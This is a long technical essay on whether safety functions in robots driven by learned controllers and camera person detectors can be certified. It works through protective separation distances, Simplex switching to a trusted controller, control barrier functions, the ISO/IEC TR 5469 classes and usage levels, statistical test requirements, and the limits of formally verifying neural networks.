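The cell's scanner has a fixed boundary, so the manufacturer can leave out SM by measuring from the edge of the space where position limits keep the arm. A system that tracks the gap between a person and the moving arm has to include SM.

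The slow column is valid only if something reliable has already slowed the arm. The manufacturer can do this without relying on the camera network by giving the scanner a second, outer field that triggers a safety-rated speed limit. Slowing from 2 to 0.75 metres a second takes 0.6 seconds, including the reaction time. A person walks 0.96 metres in that time, so the outer field must begin 2.9 metres out. This uses slightly more floor space than a single boundary, but a worker who enters only the outer field slows the arm without stopping it.

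The result depends on how fast people move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) used the older formula for a small arm and, citing the size of the workspace, assumed that people approach at no more than 0.8 metres a second. That assumption alone took 18 centimetres off the distance. The distance guarantees safety only for people who walk. A worker who runs at 3 metres a second to catch a falling tray covers 2.7 metres in the time the packing arm takes to stop, and could reach it while it is still moving.

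### Switching to a trusted controller

Stopping the robot is the crudest way to override a policy. A more flexible design, called the Simplex architecture, pairs the untrusted controller with a simple trusted one and puts a monitor between them. In every cycle, the monitor predicts where the policy's proposed command would put the arm an instant later. If the trusted controller could still bring the arm to safety from there, the monitor lets the command through. If not, it discards the command and switches control to the trusted controller.

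If the packing arm is moving towards the edge of its permitted space at 1 metre a second, it travels 10 centimetres during the reaction time and another 20 while braking, so the monitor has to switch to the trusted controller when 30 centimetres remain. At 2 metres a second, it has to switch 1 metre before the edge. The trusted controller might then brake, or withdraw the arm slowly to a parking position, which leaves the worker more room.

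An assessor would have to examine the monitor, the switch and the trusted controller, but not the policy. The assessor would also have to check that the policy cannot interfere with the other three, for example by filling the memory or taking the processor time they need.

### Control barrier functions

With a control barrier function, the safety software can correct the policy's commands a little at a time instead of discarding them. The function turns the state of the robot and its surroundings into a single number, h, which is positive when there is room to spare and zero at the edge of safety. The software then allows only commands for which

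rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

where γ is a constant that the designer chooses. As h shrinks, so does the rate at which it may go on shrinking, and at zero it may not shrink at all.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, built a control barrier function for a UR10e arm. The arm's safety margin, h, is the smallest distance between arm and person predicted during an emergency stop, minus a required minimum of 25 centimetres. With γ set to 9.65 per second, an arm with 10 centimetres to spare may use up its margin at almost 1 metre a second, and an arm with 1 centimetre to spare at a tenth of that. An optimisation program searches 500 times a second for the permitted movement closest to the planned one. If no movement is permitted, the arm brakes as hard as its motors can.

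The mathematics guarantees that h never falls below zero if it starts positive, a permitted command always exists and the model is accurate. The model assumes that the arm reacts within 0.15 seconds and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, which may not hold with a heavier load or a worn brake. It also assumes that the person's acceleration towards the arm stays constant during the stop. Most importantly, the calculation depends on the person's position, which Parma and colleagues took from a camera system that locates 18 points on the body. If the system misses someone, the calculation omits that person, and the arm can hit them without violating the condition.

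In Parma and colleagues' tests on the real arm, the arm was sometimes still moving towards a person who was closer than the minimum distance. They explain that the person had approached too quickly for the motors to reverse in time, and suggest a larger minimum distance. They still conclude that the method "mathematically guarantees safety", which is true only while its assumptions hold.

The program also failed to find an answer in time in 0.0004% of cycles, in which case the arm repeated its previous command. At 500 cycles a second, this happens about seven times an hour. A single repeated command lasts two thousandths of a second and is very unlikely to hurt anyone. But the software was written in Python and ran on an ordinary desktop processor, and a manufacturer would have to do much more before claiming level d for it. For now, a control barrier function is better suited to reducing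 how often the scanner has to intervene than to replacing the scanner.

### What a notified body could attest

For the packing cell, an assessor could attest that the arm stops from 2 metres a second within 0.8 seconds while carrying its heaviest permitted part, that the scanner and its logic respond within 0.1 seconds, that the whole chain reaches level d, and that the arm can't leave its permitted space. Another laboratory could repeat each check and should get nearly the same result.

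The certificate does not cover whether the policy picks up the right part, holds it firmly or sets it down where it will stay, so a cell whose policy failed to pack anything could have the same certificate.

Under this view, a cell may end up with no certificate and no examination by a notified body. If the camera's slow-down is not a safety function, nothing in the cell falls under items 5 and 6 of Annex I, and the scanner's maker may be able to assess its own product. Defenders of the view can answer that the law treats other industrial robots the same way, and that the manufacturer's declaration still covers the whole cell, including any object the policy might cause the robot to drop.

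### Loads, tasks and lost production

The argument works as long as a policy can only hurt people through the position, speed or force of the arm. A dropped part is the most obvious exception. ISO 13855 excludes gravity falls and the ejection of solid materials from its scope (ISO, 2024), so a distance calculated under it offers no assurance against either. Suppose a worker comes to swap a tray and the scanner stops the arm as intended, while the gripper is holding a 3-kilogram casting by its edge a metre above the worker's hand. If the casting slips, it hits the hand with about 29 joules, nearly twenty times the energy in the earlier example of permissible contact.

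Defenders of this view reply that more conventional safeguards can be added. A spring can keep the gripper closed when the power fails. The cell can also test each grasp by lifting the part slightly and holding it over the bin for half a second. This slows the work slightly, but it checks the result of the policy's decision without anyone needing to understand the policy. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition has more detailed requirements for grippers and other tools, and a new annex on their hazards.

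Sharp parts are mainly a problem where the designer relies on limiting force. A push of 100 newtons spread over a square centimetre may only leave a bruise, but on a point of one square millimetre the pressure is a hundred times higher. ISO 10218-2 suggests rounded edges, larger surfaces and soft coverings, but the manufacturer can't round off the customer's parts. Keeping people away until the arm has stopped works better, although a worker can still walk into a blade held by a motionless gripper. The risk depends heavily on the load, which the introduction to Part 2 illustrates by contrasting a hot metal bolt with a box of paper tissues. If the policy chooses what to pick up, the assessor has to assume the load will be as hazardous as the bolt.

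Hazards that come from the task itself are the most difficult. Perlo and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. The glass falls even though the robot breaks no limit on speed, force or position. Similarly, the packing policy could balance a part on the rim of a tray, and the part might fall on the worker's foot ten minutes later. A light beam across the top of the tray would detect a part that sticks out, but this kind of solution works only if the manufacturer can list what might go wrong. The manufacturer can't do that for a vision-language-action model, so certifying only the conventional layer would leave most of the risk unexamined.

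The last drawback is that the robot works more slowly. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of German firms that install robots reported that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots. They also cite a study in which safety zones that adapted to a person's movements cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed zone. In simulations by Parma and colleagues, an arm under a standard speed-and-separation rule completed 41 laps of its task in 15,000 seconds, while their best-balanced method completed 789. That comparison is extreme, because the slower arm took six minutes per lap and must have spent most of that time waiting for the simulated person to move away. In the packing cell, six one-minute tray swaps would take up 6 minutes of an eight-hour shift, or a little over 1%.

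Manufacturers can also recover some of the loss without making the learned part responsible for safety. Bajrami and colleagues found that the protective distance in one of their two cells could shrink from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, and productivity rose by an average of 9% across both cells. But they could persuade only two companies to take part, and both were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance tests. Adapting the field while the robot works would save more time, but the perception system would then need its own safety rating, as they point out, and the manufacturer would have to make learned person detection a safety function.

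### Robots that fall when the power goes

The argument so far assumes that the robot can reach a safe state by stopping. The packing arm can, because its brakes close and hold it in place when it loses power, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over. If it weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, the fall releases up to 530 joules, and the robot may land on the person it stopped to protect.

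One solution is to add the robot's height to the separation distance, but that defeats the purpose of a machine meant to work next to people. Another is to make the robot get down safely. In September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid that *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes as designed for work close to people. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that it drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. A kneeling robot falls a much shorter distance, but kneeling takes time, and every extra second adds 1.6 metres to the separation distance.

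Kneeling also needs power and balance, so the controller that keeps the robot from falling as it kneels becomes part of the safety layer and has to be as reliable as the packing cell's scanner and brakes. If that controller is learned, as is now common for legged robots, the safety case has to cover the learned software that this approach was meant to exclude. A developer could avoid this by conventionally programming a separate kneeling routine, but the routine would have to work from any posture in which the learned controller might leave the robot, including mid-stumble.

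No finished standard covers this problem yet. ISO is preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISS, the Serbian standards body, listed it as a working draft in June 2025 (*ISO/WD 25785-1*), and it has since reached the committee-draft stage, when national standards bodies comment on the text. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a component supplier in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, so publication is likely around mid-2028. The text is also due to become a European standard, which DIN, the German standards body, lists as *prEN ISO 25785-1*. It will apply only in workplaces that are closed to the public or restrict public access, and a second part on integrating these robots into applications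 is still to come.

Until then, companies that use two-legged robots bear the risk of injury and damage from falls themselves, as the trade report *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* points out. Research doesn't fill the gap, since most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) dealt with physical safety and far fewer with standards, which lag behind the technology. China may move faster, as its industry ministry is consulting from 3 to 9 December 2026 on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including mechanical and electrical safety, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), although the standards themselves have not yet been drafted.

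Koetsier (2026) objects more broadly, in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, that a robot forced to rely on collision avoidance has already gone wrong much earlier in its decisions. This hardly matters for the packing arm, since a safety layer exists to catch such errors and each one delays production by a few seconds. It matters more for a humanoid, because every emergency stop is a difficult movement that can itself fail. A policy that often triggers stops therefore makes the robot more dangerous, so an assessor can't ignore how well the policy behaves.

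## The view that a learned safety function can be certified

Some people think a notified body can judge whether learned software is good enough for a safety case to depend on. They point out that engineers in functional safety, the field that deals with safety functions and their failures, have faced a similar problem. Programs have handled emergency stops for decades, even though no one can prove that a long program is free of mistakes. Supporters want to extend the methods that made this possible to trained networks.

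Many proponents of this view would do the certifying or are writing the rules for it. Qt Group's *Future-Proofing Physical AI Systems for Certification Readiness*, a notice for a webinar in May 2026, announced that the German testing company TÜV Rheinland would outline the certification process under a coming specification. TÜV AUSTRIA has its own framework, which sets minimum requirements according to risk and includes statistical tests on independent data. The consultancy Reynolds & Moore, which has an engineer voting in the working group for the specification, warns that AI systems face serious hurdles in certification without a defined safety framework. TÜV Rheinland, TÜV AUSTRIA and Reynolds & Moore all stand to earn money from such a framework.

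Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, gives a better reason in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. He expects that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain taking the risk, but that he may one day have to explain leaving AI out when it would have prevented an accident. In the packing cell, a worker who climbs onto a pallet and leans over the bin may be above the scanner's beam, where only the camera can detect them. The manufacturer could add the camera as an uncertified extra, but would then have less reason to pay for good data and thorough tests.

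### Confidence from the development process

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and industry-specific standards build on it. It defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. SIL 2 covers the same range of dangerous failures per hour as performance level d.

As with performance levels, that rate covers only random hardware failures. Software failures are systematic, so for software IEC 61508 relies on a controlled development process, which becomes stricter as the level rises. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of a new edition of the part on software, sets out a process that runs from specifying the safety requirements through design, coding and several stages of testing to final validation. It also has requirements for programming tools and later changes.

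Suppose a robot arm must slow down when someone enters the scanner's outer field. An assessor can accept conventional software for this function at SIL 2 if the developer has traced the code to a written requirement, tested it at the edge of the field and recorded who reviewed it. The assessor can do so even though nobody has observed the software running for the million hours that the failure rate refers to. The same lack of observation is therefore not, by itself, a reason to refuse a certificate for a neural network.

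EU legislators also rely heavily on process. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits the AI Act's high-risk articles into 87 requirements and finds that only a minority directly address risks specific to AI. Most require companies to run a process or keep documents. These are largely the requirements that the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

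The process for ordinary software doesn't transfer directly to learned functions. The main international document on the subject is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It describes three obstacles. The choice of training data largely replaces the written specification, so a reviewer can't trace a behaviour back to a single requirement. Safety measures also interact. If the developer adds pictures of crouching workers, training also changes the parameters that recognise standing ones. Finally, testers can't work through a network branch by branch as they can with ordinary code, because its structure doesn't correspond to the problem in the same way.

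In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband of Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of TÜV Rheinland argue that many machine-learning models are statistical models, and that the developer should therefore reserve part of the permitted rate of dangerous failures for the model's own errors. This is stricter than the treatment of ordinary software, whose errors are not assigned a rate. It is also more realistic for a person detector, because the developer knows before selling it that it will miss someone.

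### What developers have to add for machine learning

The developer first has to state the conditions in which the function will work. For the packing cell's camera, these might include the range of light levels, the camera's height, the number of people in view and the types of tray. Without such limits, nobody can tell whether the data are complete.

TR 5469 then links the data to the hazards in the risk assessment. The data must include enough examples of every dangerous situation to cover its reasonable variations, and the network's output must stay stable when an image changes in ways that shouldn't matter. If one hazard is a worker crouching beside the bin, the developer needs images of people crouching at different distances, in different clothes and partly behind trays. A high overall detection rate can hide a failure on one hazard. Suppose 10,000 test images each show one person,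 100 of whom are crouching, and the network misses 20 people, all of them crouching. It detects 99.8% of people overall but misses 20% of those who are crouching.

Training records replace much of the paperwork that accompanies ordinary code. They show where the images came from, who labelled them, and which version of the data produced which network. They also help show that the training set contains no test images, which would inflate the test results. The car industry has made a similar change with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which covers work from safety requirements and data quality to the final safety argument. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 shifts the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and tools. TÜV Rheinland (2026) has certified a carmaker's development processes under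 it, though not a product.

Robustness tests repeat the evaluation with altered images, such as dimmed, blurred or slightly shifted ones. They matter because a deep network's output can change in response to disturbances a person would hardly notice.

During operation, a monitor can compare each image with the training data and slow the arm if the difference is too large. It can also check the output for implausible changes, such as a person vanishing from the middle of the cell between one image and the next. The network's confidence score is a poor substitute for these checks, since networks often assign high confidence to wrong outputs. A monitor would probably detect a fogged lens, but it is less likely to detect a crouching worker whose back looks like a sack of parts, because the image as a whole looks normal.

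Redundancy can help with such cases if the second detector makes different mistakes. Two networks trained on the same images are likely to miss the same worker. A thermal camera with its own network and training data has a better chance of detecting a worker the first camera missed.

### Classes of technology and levels of use

How much of this extra work a system needs depends on the technology and on what the system does. TR 5469 puts a technology in class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional-safety standards, as they can with a simple formula whose few parameters they have checked. A technology is in class II if those standards are not enough but additional methods can make up for what they lack, and in class III if no known methods can. A single system can contain technologies from more than one class. The software library that multiplies a network's numbers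 may be in class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in class II or III.

The report has six usage levels, shown here with examples from the packing cell.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in a safety function | The camera slows the arm, and the scanner's boundary allows only for a slow arm |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but makes no decisions for it | A network warns that the scanner's window is dirty |
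| B1 | Helps only in development, but the resulting function can decide automatically | An AI tool writes part of the safety logic |
| B2 | Helps only in development, and the function does not decide automatically | An AI tool helps to design a display that warns the operator |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The camera slows the arm, but the scanner's boundary allows for full speed |
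| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A network on a separate computer counts full trays |

Existing safety methods are enough for class I at every level, and for every class at level D. A class II technology at levels A1 to C needs extra requirements suited to its use. For class III at those levels, no adequate set of requirements was known when the report was written. The report also allows a system to keep learning during use only at level D, so the packing cell's camera network would have to be frozen.

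The manufacturer can move the camera from A1 to C by enlarging the scanner's boundary, without changing the network. Moving the network from class III to class II is harder, because it requires methods good enough to show that the network is safe. Disagreements about certification are often about which of these two classes a neural network belongs to.

### TS 22440 and the next edition of IEC 61508

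A technical report provides information but does not set requirements that an assessor could check. ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that will set such requirements. According to BSI, a joint working group of the committees for AI and for functional safety is writing it. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as requirements for use with existing functional-safety standards. They will apply to AI inside a safety function, to conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and to AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples.

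A Reynolds & Moore course in October 2026 covered the draft's main contents, including the classification of AI technology, a development cycle for AI within the usual safety cycle, failures specific to AI, ways to reduce risk, and requirements for testing. The organisers warned that the text could still change. Comments on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The specification does not seem to have been finished by early December.

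The published edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, offers little help. It mentions AI mainly as a way for software to correct faults while running, and advises against this above SIL 1. Voting on the first part of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, though IEC still listed it as in development two days later. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

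The draft third edition that BSI put out for comment covers class I software directly and class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It does not cover class III software, although developers may still apply a SIL to the hardware that runs it. If the third edition appears before TS 22440, it will refer developers of class II systems to an unfinished document.

Other industries are more cautious. *Railway Applications*, a planned amendment on railway software, would acknowledge the potential of machine learning in "non-safety-critical areas".

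### A structured argument and a published example

Besides producing test reports and training records, the developer has to show how each one supports the conclusion that the system is safe. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a method for doing this called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems).

AMLAS has six stages. In the first three, the developer defines what the learned component does in the larger system, turns the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component, and justifies the data. In the last three, the developer trains the model, verifies it on separate data, and integrates it into the finished system. Each stage has a template that links a claim to its evidence and marks the choices the developer has to defend. AMLAS doesn't set pass marks, so a developer can follow every stage and still produce a weak argument.

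Borg and colleagues used the method in *Ergo, SMIRK Is Safe* (2023), a complete and public safety case. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator and brakes the car for pedestrians. When its radar reports an object ahead, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network rejects images that look too different from the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for something unfamiliar. They restricted the conditions to a simple road scene in good weather and generated the training and test images in the simulator, which also supplied the correct labels.

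Borg and colleagues required the detector to recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy and to miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it could miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. Automatic braking can still work after a single miss if the detector finds the pedestrian in the next image, a tenth of a second later. They concluded that the component was safe within its narrow conditions. Their work shows that it is possible to build a complete safety argument for a neural network, but a detector that works on simulated pedestrians may do much worse on real ones.

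### The argument for the packing cell's camera

Suppose the manufacturer chooses the compact layout, in which the scanner's boundary allows only for a slow arm. The main claim is then that the camera system slows the arm in time whenever someone approaches, reliably enough for performance level d. The manufacturer could support this claim as follows.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The target for missed people is strict enough | Risk assessment, stopping times, number of approaches per shift, failure rates of the hardware |
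| The data represent the people who will come near the arm | Image counts by posture, clothing and light level, with a second person's check of the labels |
| The network in the cell is the one the developer tested | Version records and a checksum of the parameter file |
| The network meets the target on new data | Recorded approaches that played no part in training, with separate results for each posture and for dimmed or blurred images |
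| The whole system works in the cell | Trials with the installed camera and computer, measured delays, and a test of the monitor with a dirty lens |

Braband and Schäbe's idea can supply the number that the first claim needs. Level d allows one dangerous failure per million hours. If the camera, the computer and the speed-limiting circuit account for 0.6 of that, 0.4 remains for missed people. Six tray swaps in an eight-hour shift make 0.75 approaches an hour. If every missed approach counts as dangerous, the network can miss at most about one approach in 1.9 million.

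This step is often harder for carmakers than for the manufacturer of a packing cell, who can at least count the approaches. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component.

To plan tests for the fourth claim, the manufacturer could borrow a method from medical devices. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, discuss frozen networks that inspect high-risk devices such as implants for defects. Manufacturers first check that the inspection system is correctly installed, then that it works across the expected conditions, and finally that it performs consistently in production. A common formula gives the number of defective samples that the system must catch without a single miss:

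n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability)

For the typical 95% confidence and 99% reliability, n is 299. Good practice is to include borderline defects, and artificial ones if real ones are scarce. The packing cell's manufacturer could similarly ask volunteers to crouch, run and reach around trays.

A notified body would probably find the fourth claim the weakest. A perfect score on 299 approaches supports a miss rate of about one in a hundred, but the target is one in 1.9 million. Supporting that target by the same formula would take more than five million approaches. The result also doesn't cover postures that nobody thought to include in the test.

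The manufacturer can respond by changing the design. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a battery estimator, notes that developers may have to adjust the requirements on an AI system that can't meet them, and that this takes repeated feedback between the AI and the surrounding system's safety concept. In the packing cell, the manufacturer could add a thermal camera with its own network and let either detector slow the arm. If the two detectors' misses were independent, each could miss one approach in 1,400 and together they would meet the target. By the same formula, each detector would need about 4,200 recorded approaches without a miss, which a company could collect in a few months from several cells.

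The weakest step is therefore the assumption that the two detectors fail independently. A metal tray can hide a crouching worker from both cameras, and even a modest number of shared misses would invalidate the calculation. If both detectors miss one approach in 100,000 because something blocks their view, the system fails at least that often, however good the two networks are. The manufacturer could mount the cameras on opposite sides of the cell and test them together on the postures that are hardest to detect, but would still need to persuade the notified body that no common cause of failure remains.

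### Why a detector is easier to certify than a policy

A tester can count the camera network's misses, but a policy's movements have no single right answer, so someone has to decide whether each one was safe. TR 5469 notes that engineers may struggle to build a reliable source of right answers for systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards for their own attempts.

Recorded data are also less useful for testing a policy than a detector. The manufacturer can replay the same 4,200 approaches to every new version of the detector. But if a new policy moves the gripper two centimetres further left, the parts shift differently, and the old recording no longer shows what the policy would have seen next. The manufacturer therefore has to test the new policy in a simulator or on the real arm. If it uses a simulator, the simulator becomes part of the safety argument, and the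 manufacturer has to show that it suits the purpose, can reveal faults, works correctly and matches reality closely enough. Matching reality is harder for a policy than for a detector, because a collision between two oily castings in a bin is harder to simulate realistically than an image of a worker.

The robot can also respond to an uncertain detection simply and safely by slowing the arm. It may have no equally safe option when a policy's output is uncertain about how to put down a heavy part, since stopping leaves the part hanging in the gripper.

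Some supporters want to go beyond detectors. Reynolds & Moore list "AI-based behavioral decision-making in robotics" among the intended uses of TS 22440. Where testers have no reliable correct answers to check the AI against, TR 5469 suggests comparing it with a well-tested alternative, or redesigning the system so that the risks no longer depend on the AI. For the packing arm, the redesign would mean relying on the scanner and the limits on speed and position. A vision-language-action model would probably need stronger separation. If it belongs to class III, TR 5469 offers a route only at level D, where the manufacturer must show that the model cannot affect the safety functions.

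## The view that present evidence is too weak for a certificate

The packing cell's manufacturer could complete every step of the safety argument for its camera system and still lack good evidence that the system misses fewer than one approach in 1.9 million. On a stricter view of certification, a notified body should refuse the certificate if no method can show that a complex learned controller is as reliable as its safety function requires, however careful the developer has been.

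The argument is older than learned robots. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that there was no way to show that complex software meets extreme reliability targets, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in an airliner. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, made much the same case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

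Specialists in other fields have since expressed similar doubts about learned systems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a report on a yearly contest for software that proves properties of neural networks, calls such verification "an open problem". In safety engineering, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that even extensive scenario tests of a self-driving car leave the remaining risk unknown. None of these works is about the Machinery Regulation, so they do not by themselves establish that a notified body should refuse a certificate.

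### What running without failure can show

The most direct evidence of reliability is a long run without a dangerous failure. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of r per hour, and its failures are independent of one another. Its chance of running for t hours without failing is then e^(−rt). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the tester makes t long enough that a system with rate r would have only a 5% chance of passing:

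e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

The upper limit for performance level d is one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller stays below that limit would take about 3 million hours of testing without a dangerous failure, or about 342 years for a single robot running continuously.

| Performance level | Upper limit, failures per million hours | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 robots running without pause |
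|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 30,000 | 12 days |
| b | 10 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| c | 3 | 1 million | 14 months |
| d | 1 | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| e | 0.1 | 30 million | 34 years |

The 95% means that a system with a worse rate than r would have failed at least once in 95% of such tests, not that there is a 95% chance that this system's rate is below r. Allowing for one failure raises the requirement for level d to 4.7 million hours. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), carmakers use the same formula to determine how far test vehicles must drive under ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that can arise without any component failing.

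The camera in the packing cell needs 7.5 million hours rather than 3 million, because missed people can account for at most 0.4 dangerous failures per million hours. Those hours have to include the usual number of approaches, since the camera can only miss people when they are there.

A retrained network is a different system, so the count of test hours starts again after each relevant change. A manufacturer that tests 100 robots and retrains every three months can collect at most about 220,000 hours on one version. That is enough to show a rate below 14 failures per million hours, which corresponds to performance level a.

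A large manufacturer with 10,000 cells could accumulate 7.5 million hours in about a month. During that time, every scanner can use the larger boundary to protect workers while the camera system runs without controlling the arm. Whenever the scanner detects something and the camera system doesn't, an engineer checks the image. Butler and Finelli called testing infeasible for rates below one failure per ten million hours, and level d is less strict than that. The obstacles at level d are therefore practical. Few robot makers have 10,000 similar cells, and comparison with the scanner would not catch the camera missing a worker who stands on a pallet above the scanner's beam.

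### Independence and unchanged conditions

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that conditions stay the same. Learned detectors strain both assumptions.

A camera that takes ten images a second records 200 images of a worker who crouches beside the bin for 20 seconds. If the network misses the worker in the first image, it will probably miss them in most of the others, so the 200 images are closer to one test than to 200. Separate approaches can also be too alike to count as independent tests. If the same six workers swap trays all year in the same blue overalls, even a million approaches are little evidence of how the network will respond to a seventh worker in a grey coat.

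Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied what an assessor can conclude when test results may be correlated. In some of their scenarios, a run without failures justified less confidence than a run with a few, plausibly because a perfect record fits both a very reliable system and a mediocre one that has met the same easy case repeatedly. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier results in which even small departures from independence had a significant effect.

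Conditions matter more for a detector than for a relay, because a detector's miss rate depends on who and what is in view. Suppose the network misses half of the people who carry a large box in front of them. In a factory where people carry such boxes in one approach in ten million, the camera easily meets its target. Testing it there would not reveal that it would miss one approach in 200 in a factory where people carry them in one approach in a hundred.

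### What a proof about a neural network covers

Testing samples the inputs that a controller might receive. Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a defined set. Suppose one neuron computes 2x − y, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, and nobody has to test every combination to know that. A verification tool computes bounds like these for each layer in turn. If the final bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, many tools split the problem into smaller pieces and repeat the calculation on each. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

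For networks that classify images, verification tools usually check robustness. The tool takes one picture, lets every pixel value vary slightly and tries to prove that the network's classification stays the same. One task in the 2025 contest used 32-by-32-pixel pictures and allowed each value to change by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. To make the task manageable, its designers had reduced the networks to about 70,000 parameters, and the reduced networks classified only about 60% of the unaltered pictures correctly.

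Another task was closer to the work of the packing cell's camera. Its designers had taken YOLO, a well-known object detector, and replaced the main part with a much smaller network. The tool had to prove that at least one of the detector's boxes would still identify the object in a 52-by-52-pixel image. The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters, and its tasks ranged from changing a single pixel to changing the whole picture. Fewer than half of the teams voted to include it in the main track.

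Such proofs are gradually becoming possible for larger networks, but each still covers only one photograph and its near-copies. If the worker in the photograph takes a small step to the left, pixels along the edge of the body change from the blue of the overalls to the grey of the floor. The proof no longer applies, because those pixels have changed by far more than the 1/255 it allows.

For a network that controls a machine, the tool also has to follow the machine's movement, because each command affects the next input. It starts with a range of positions and speeds, calculates every state the machine could reach a moment later, and repeats this until the end of the period. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 tasks. The networks with reported sizes had between 20 and 500 neurons per layer, and no machine had more than 12 state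 variables. The table shows some results for CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich.

| Task | Period covered | Result with CORA |
|---|---|---|
| A small drone climbs to a set height and stays there | 5 s | Proved in 33 s |
| A simplified robot avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal | 6 s | Proved in 412 s, or in 2 s for a network that developers had trained to be more robust |
| A cart balances a pole | 10 s | Proved only for a smaller range of starting states |
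| A two-link pendulum stays within set limits | 0.4 s | Found a violation |
| A spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | 40 s | No answer |

The simplified robot started from rest inside a square 0.2 units wide, always facing the same way, and had to avoid one obstacle in a known place. Its network received the robot's exact position, heading and speed. The packing cell's policy, by contrast, works from sensor readings for hours at a time, in a bin where oily castings slide against each other. No problem in the 2026 comparison was nearly as hard as that, and a vision-language-action model can have billions of parameters.

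A missing proof doesn't mean that a controller is unsafe. The simulated docking manoeuvres looked stable, but CORA's estimate of the possible states grew until it was useless. A method from the developers of NNV, another verification tool, copes better with large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees, so an assessor would again have to ask whether the sample represents real use.

### No definition of a person

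Even a perfect verification tool would need a statement to prove. For the arm's speed limit, the statement is simply that the speed never exceeds 2 metres a second. For the camera, it would be that the network reports a person whenever one is present, but "a person is present" has no mathematical definition over camera images. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, and nobody has a formula that picks out the combinations that show a person. If such a formula existed, the manufacturer could use it as the detector instead of training a network.

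Developers work around this by asking people to label images, but the labels define the right answer only for those images. Labellers also have to decide whether a boot sticking out from behind a tray or a face on a safety poster counts as a person.

A more ambitious solution is to replace the camera with a network that generates images from a few numbers. In one task that Kaulen and colleagues describe, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. The tool must prove that a second network estimates the distance correctly from the picture. The statement to be proved is precise because the true distance is one of the inputs. However, the proof covers only the pictures that the generator can draw. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its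 surroundings, which may not match reality.

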